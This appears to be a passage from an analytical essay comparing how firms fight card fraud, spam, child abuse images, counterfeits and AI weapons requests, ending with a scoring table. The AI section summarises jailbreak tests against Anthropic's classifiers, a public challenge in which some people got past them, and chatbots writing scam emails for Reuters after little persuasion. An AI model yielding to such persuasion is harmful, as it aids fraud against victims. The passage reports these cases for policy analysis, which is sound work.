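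European customers often have less protection from losses than Americans do. In several countries they bore more than half of card fraud losses, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Europe therefore seems to have achieved low fraud rates partly by requiring companies to make specific checks, much as Taiwan did with advertisers. These checks don't stop every kind of fraud, and the EBA warns that criminals increasingly manipulate people into approving payments themselves. European card losses rose by 29% in 2024.

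### Cash machines in America and Britain

Cash machines offer an older comparison, in which the technology was similar but the law differed between the United States and Britain. Most machines around 1990 used some version of a system designed by IBM. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* describes what happened when customers in both countries found withdrawals on their accounts that they hadn't made.

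In the United States, a court accepted a customer's word over that of her bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was cheating. Some customers did cheat, which cost the average bank an estimated $15,000 a year. British banks said their systems couldn't be wrong, and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

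The British approach also kept banks from learning how thefts happened. When bank staff stole from an account, the withdrawals were usually made at machines near the victim's home. Banks took this as proof that the customer had been careless, reasoning that a security fault would produce withdrawals all over the country. Branches turned complainants away, so the banks had no central record of complaints in which to spot patterns.

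In 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine withdrawals made each day. Pressure from a lawsuit raised the estimate in stages to one withdrawal in 34,000. Anderson guessed the true figure was about one in 10,000. At that rate, roughly a quarter of people who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have at least one problem.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* reports that American banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. British, Norwegian and Dutch banks, which left customers to prove their case, all had similar trouble. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls that the economist Hal Varian later explained this to him as moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else bears the loss, as British banks did when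 their customers paid for fraud.

This is good evidence that liability can matter more than technology, especially as Anderson found that most of the frauds exploited simple mistakes and bad management. But he was working as an expert for customers suing the banks, and he acknowledged that British losses were hard to measure. Figures for cards used in person also show that the ranking has changed since then. British losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, which UK Finance attributes to chip technology in Britain and its spread abroad.

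### Email spam

Spammers change their wording to get past filters and open new accounts when they lose old ones. People who receive spam generally can't sue the email provider for delivering it, and US law on commercial email mainly regulates the sender. Despite this weak liability, email filters are strong. Google says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google can't count phishing messages that nobody recognised, but it learns about many of its misses because users mark them as spam.

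Email providers have their own reasons to filter spam. It annoys the users they want to keep, and spammers pay them nothing. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million worldwide. The cost would have been much higher if firms hadn't invested in filtering. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes their finding that email servers needed more than five times as much capacity because of spam.

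Spam is also easier to detect than a scam ad in some ways. By the server figure, about four-fifths of the load was spam, so a filter had plenty of examples to learn from. A spammer typically sends almost the same message to huge numbers of people, so complaints from the first few can protect the rest. A legitimate message that the filter catches by mistake usually goes to a junk folder, where the recipient can still find it.

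The email case shows that a company can fight a determined adversary even when it faces little threat of damages. It doesn't show that a company will fight abuse just because it earns no advertising income from it, since Meta also neglected scam messages and fake listings that earned it nothing. Email providers had a direct cost to avoid as well.

### Child abuse images

Companies match known child abuse images much as they match songs, but the victims have almost no market power. Many are children, and adults who were abused as children can rarely find the copies themselves.

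The best-known tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. The software shrinks an image, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. The resulting string of numbers, called a hash, barely changes if somebody resizes the picture or saves it in another format. Companies compare uploads with hashes of images that trained reviewers have already identified, so they don't need to store the images themselves.

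Section 230 doesn't shield online services from federal criminal law, and distributing or knowingly possessing child sexual abuse images is a federal crime. A service that learns of such an image must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, and can be fined up to $1 million if it deliberately fails to do so. But under the statute, services don't have to search for the images.

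Companies' voluntary efforts therefore vary enormously. In 2023 Facebook made about 17.8 million reports to the center and Apple made 267. Apple had abandoned a plan to check photos uploaded to iCloud in 2022, after privacy researchers objected. People share pictures on Facebook and mostly store them on iCloud, so the number of reports would differ even if both companies searched equally hard, but a gap that large must come mainly from how hard each one looked.

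Most large social networks do scan for such material, partly because they would risk prosecution if they ignored the problem and partly because few advertisers want to appear beside it. Police, charities and politicians also press companies on the victims' behalf, so complainant power doesn't have to belong to the victims themselves.

New images of child sexual abuse are harder to find than known ones because nobody has hashed them yet. Platforms have to use a classifier to determine whether the person is a child and whether the picture is abusive. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. The victims, the law and the effect on revenue are much the same for new and known images, so technical difficulty explains this difference.

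### Counterfeit goods

Marketplaces can detect only some counterfeit listings automatically. Software can recognise a brand's logo, but a seller can advertise a fake handbag with a photograph of a real one. But the brand's owner has a trademark, and a marketplace that ignores a notice about a specific listing risks liability under *Tiffany v. eBay*.

In 2017, Amazon opened its current Brand Registry to companies with a trademark. These companies give Amazon their logos and product details, which its software uses to look for fakes. A further programme lets approved brands take down listings themselves. As with Content ID, the strongest tools go to those with registered rights and staff to use them.

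Amazon says that it blocks more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand has to report them. That figure leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, just as Meta's and Google's figures leave out unnoticed scam ads. In an independent test reported in 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, bought 47 items from third-party sellers on five popular shopping sites and found that 20 were counterfeit. It had chosen types of product that counterfeiters often copy, so the result isn't an estimate for all goods, and marketplaces have added many checks since.

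A dangerous product with no famous brand on it gives nobody a trademark claim. Spier and Van Loo point out that merchants kept selling toys with dangerous levels of lead on Amazon, along with defective helmets linked to motorcycle deaths. This fits the explanation based on complainants' power, but lead can't be seen in a listing, so the technical explanation fits too.

Since June 2023, US law has required online marketplaces to verify the identity and bank details of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year, whether their goods are branded or unbranded. No equivalent federal law requires platforms to verify all advertisers.

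### Requests for help with weapons and hacking

AI chatbot makers try to stop people from using chatbots to develop biological weapons, even though requests for such help are hard to detect. The requests are very rare, there is no original to match them against, and people can rephrase the question or pretend to be students. Technical difficulty therefore does not determine how hard companies try.

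They have built some of their most elaborate filters for this purpose. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that it had trained classifiers on written descriptions of permitted and forbidden material and tested them with 10,000 attempts to trick its chatbot, Claude. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, though a few people still got past the classifiers in a public challenge soon afterwards. The classifiers raised computing costs by about 24% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is 3,800 more refusals per million requests, almost all of them affecting harmless users.

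There are few potential plaintiffs, because nobody is known to have suffered an attack planned this way. Companies and governments mostly justify the filters by how bad the worst case would be. When Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised governments they would publish plans for handling severe risks. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models must assess risks including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

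Self-interest probably helps as well. Few customers pay for advice on pathogens, so the filters cost little in lost sales, and a disaster could bring severe regulation.

Hacking is a harder commercial problem because security staff, who are valuable customers, also ask how to exploit flaws so that they can fix them. In February 2026 OpenAI began offering fuller access to security professionals who verify their identity. Like advertiser verification, this deals with ambiguous requests by checking who is making them.

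The same companies' chatbots wrote scam emails for Reuters after little persuasion. Part of the reason is technical. Filtering by subject matter works much better for viruses than for scam emails, because millions of people need fundraising emails and very few need to make a virus spread faster. But in Squire's test of a furniture scam, the buyer sometimes paid even after a model had recognised a possible scam. Better detection alone wouldn't have prevented those payments.

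### Scoring the harms

Technical difficulty makes a clear difference when other things are nearly equal, as they are between redirection scams and dishonest-payee scams, or between known and new child abuse images. It is much less useful for predicting which harms companies fight hard. Card fraud, weapons requests and scam ads are all difficult to detect, but only scam ads also involve weak liability, weak complainants and revenue lost through enforcement.

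The scores below are rough judgements for large companies, mainly under US law, and each cell gives its main basis.

| Harm | Liability | Complainant power | Revenue effect of enforcing | Technical difficulty | Enforcement strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement on YouTube | Medium: large damages, but Section 512 and *Cox* limit the risk | High: labels and studios | Neutral or positive: most claims keep the ads running | Low: owners supply reference copies | High for major labels, whose recordings Content ID claimed about 90% of the time; lower for others |
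| Scam ads on Meta | Low: Section 230 | Low: scattered victims | Negative: lost ad sales | High: no reference copy | Low: flagged advertisers stayed below a 95% threshold |
| Impersonation of ordinary people on Meta | Low: Section 230 | Low: a complaint form | Slightly negative: staff time | Medium: one identity to check after a report | Low: more than 100 reports about one account, by its owner's estimate |
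| Card fraud | High: $50 limit for credit card customers | Medium: customers can dispute payments | Positive: fewer refunds | High: no reference copy, adaptive thieves | Fairly high: British issuers stop 69% by value |
| Email spam | Low: the law targets senders | Medium: users can leave | Positive: lower costs, happier users | Medium: adaptive, but sent in bulk | High: Google reports blocking over 99.9% |
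| Known child abuse images | High: criminal law and a duty to report | Medium: police and charities act for victims | Roughly neutral: little income at stake | Low: hash matching | High where companies scan, low where they don't |
| Counterfeit goods | Medium: liability after a specific notice | High for big brands | Mixed: lost fees, but brands stay | Medium: logos match, photographs mislead | Medium: registries help, but auditors bought 20 fakes among 47 items |
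| Biological weapons requests | Low so far: no known victims | Medium: governments press for safeguards | Slightly negative: computing costs and some refusals | High: rare and easy to disguise | Fairly high: 4.4% of attempts succeeded in Anthropic's test |
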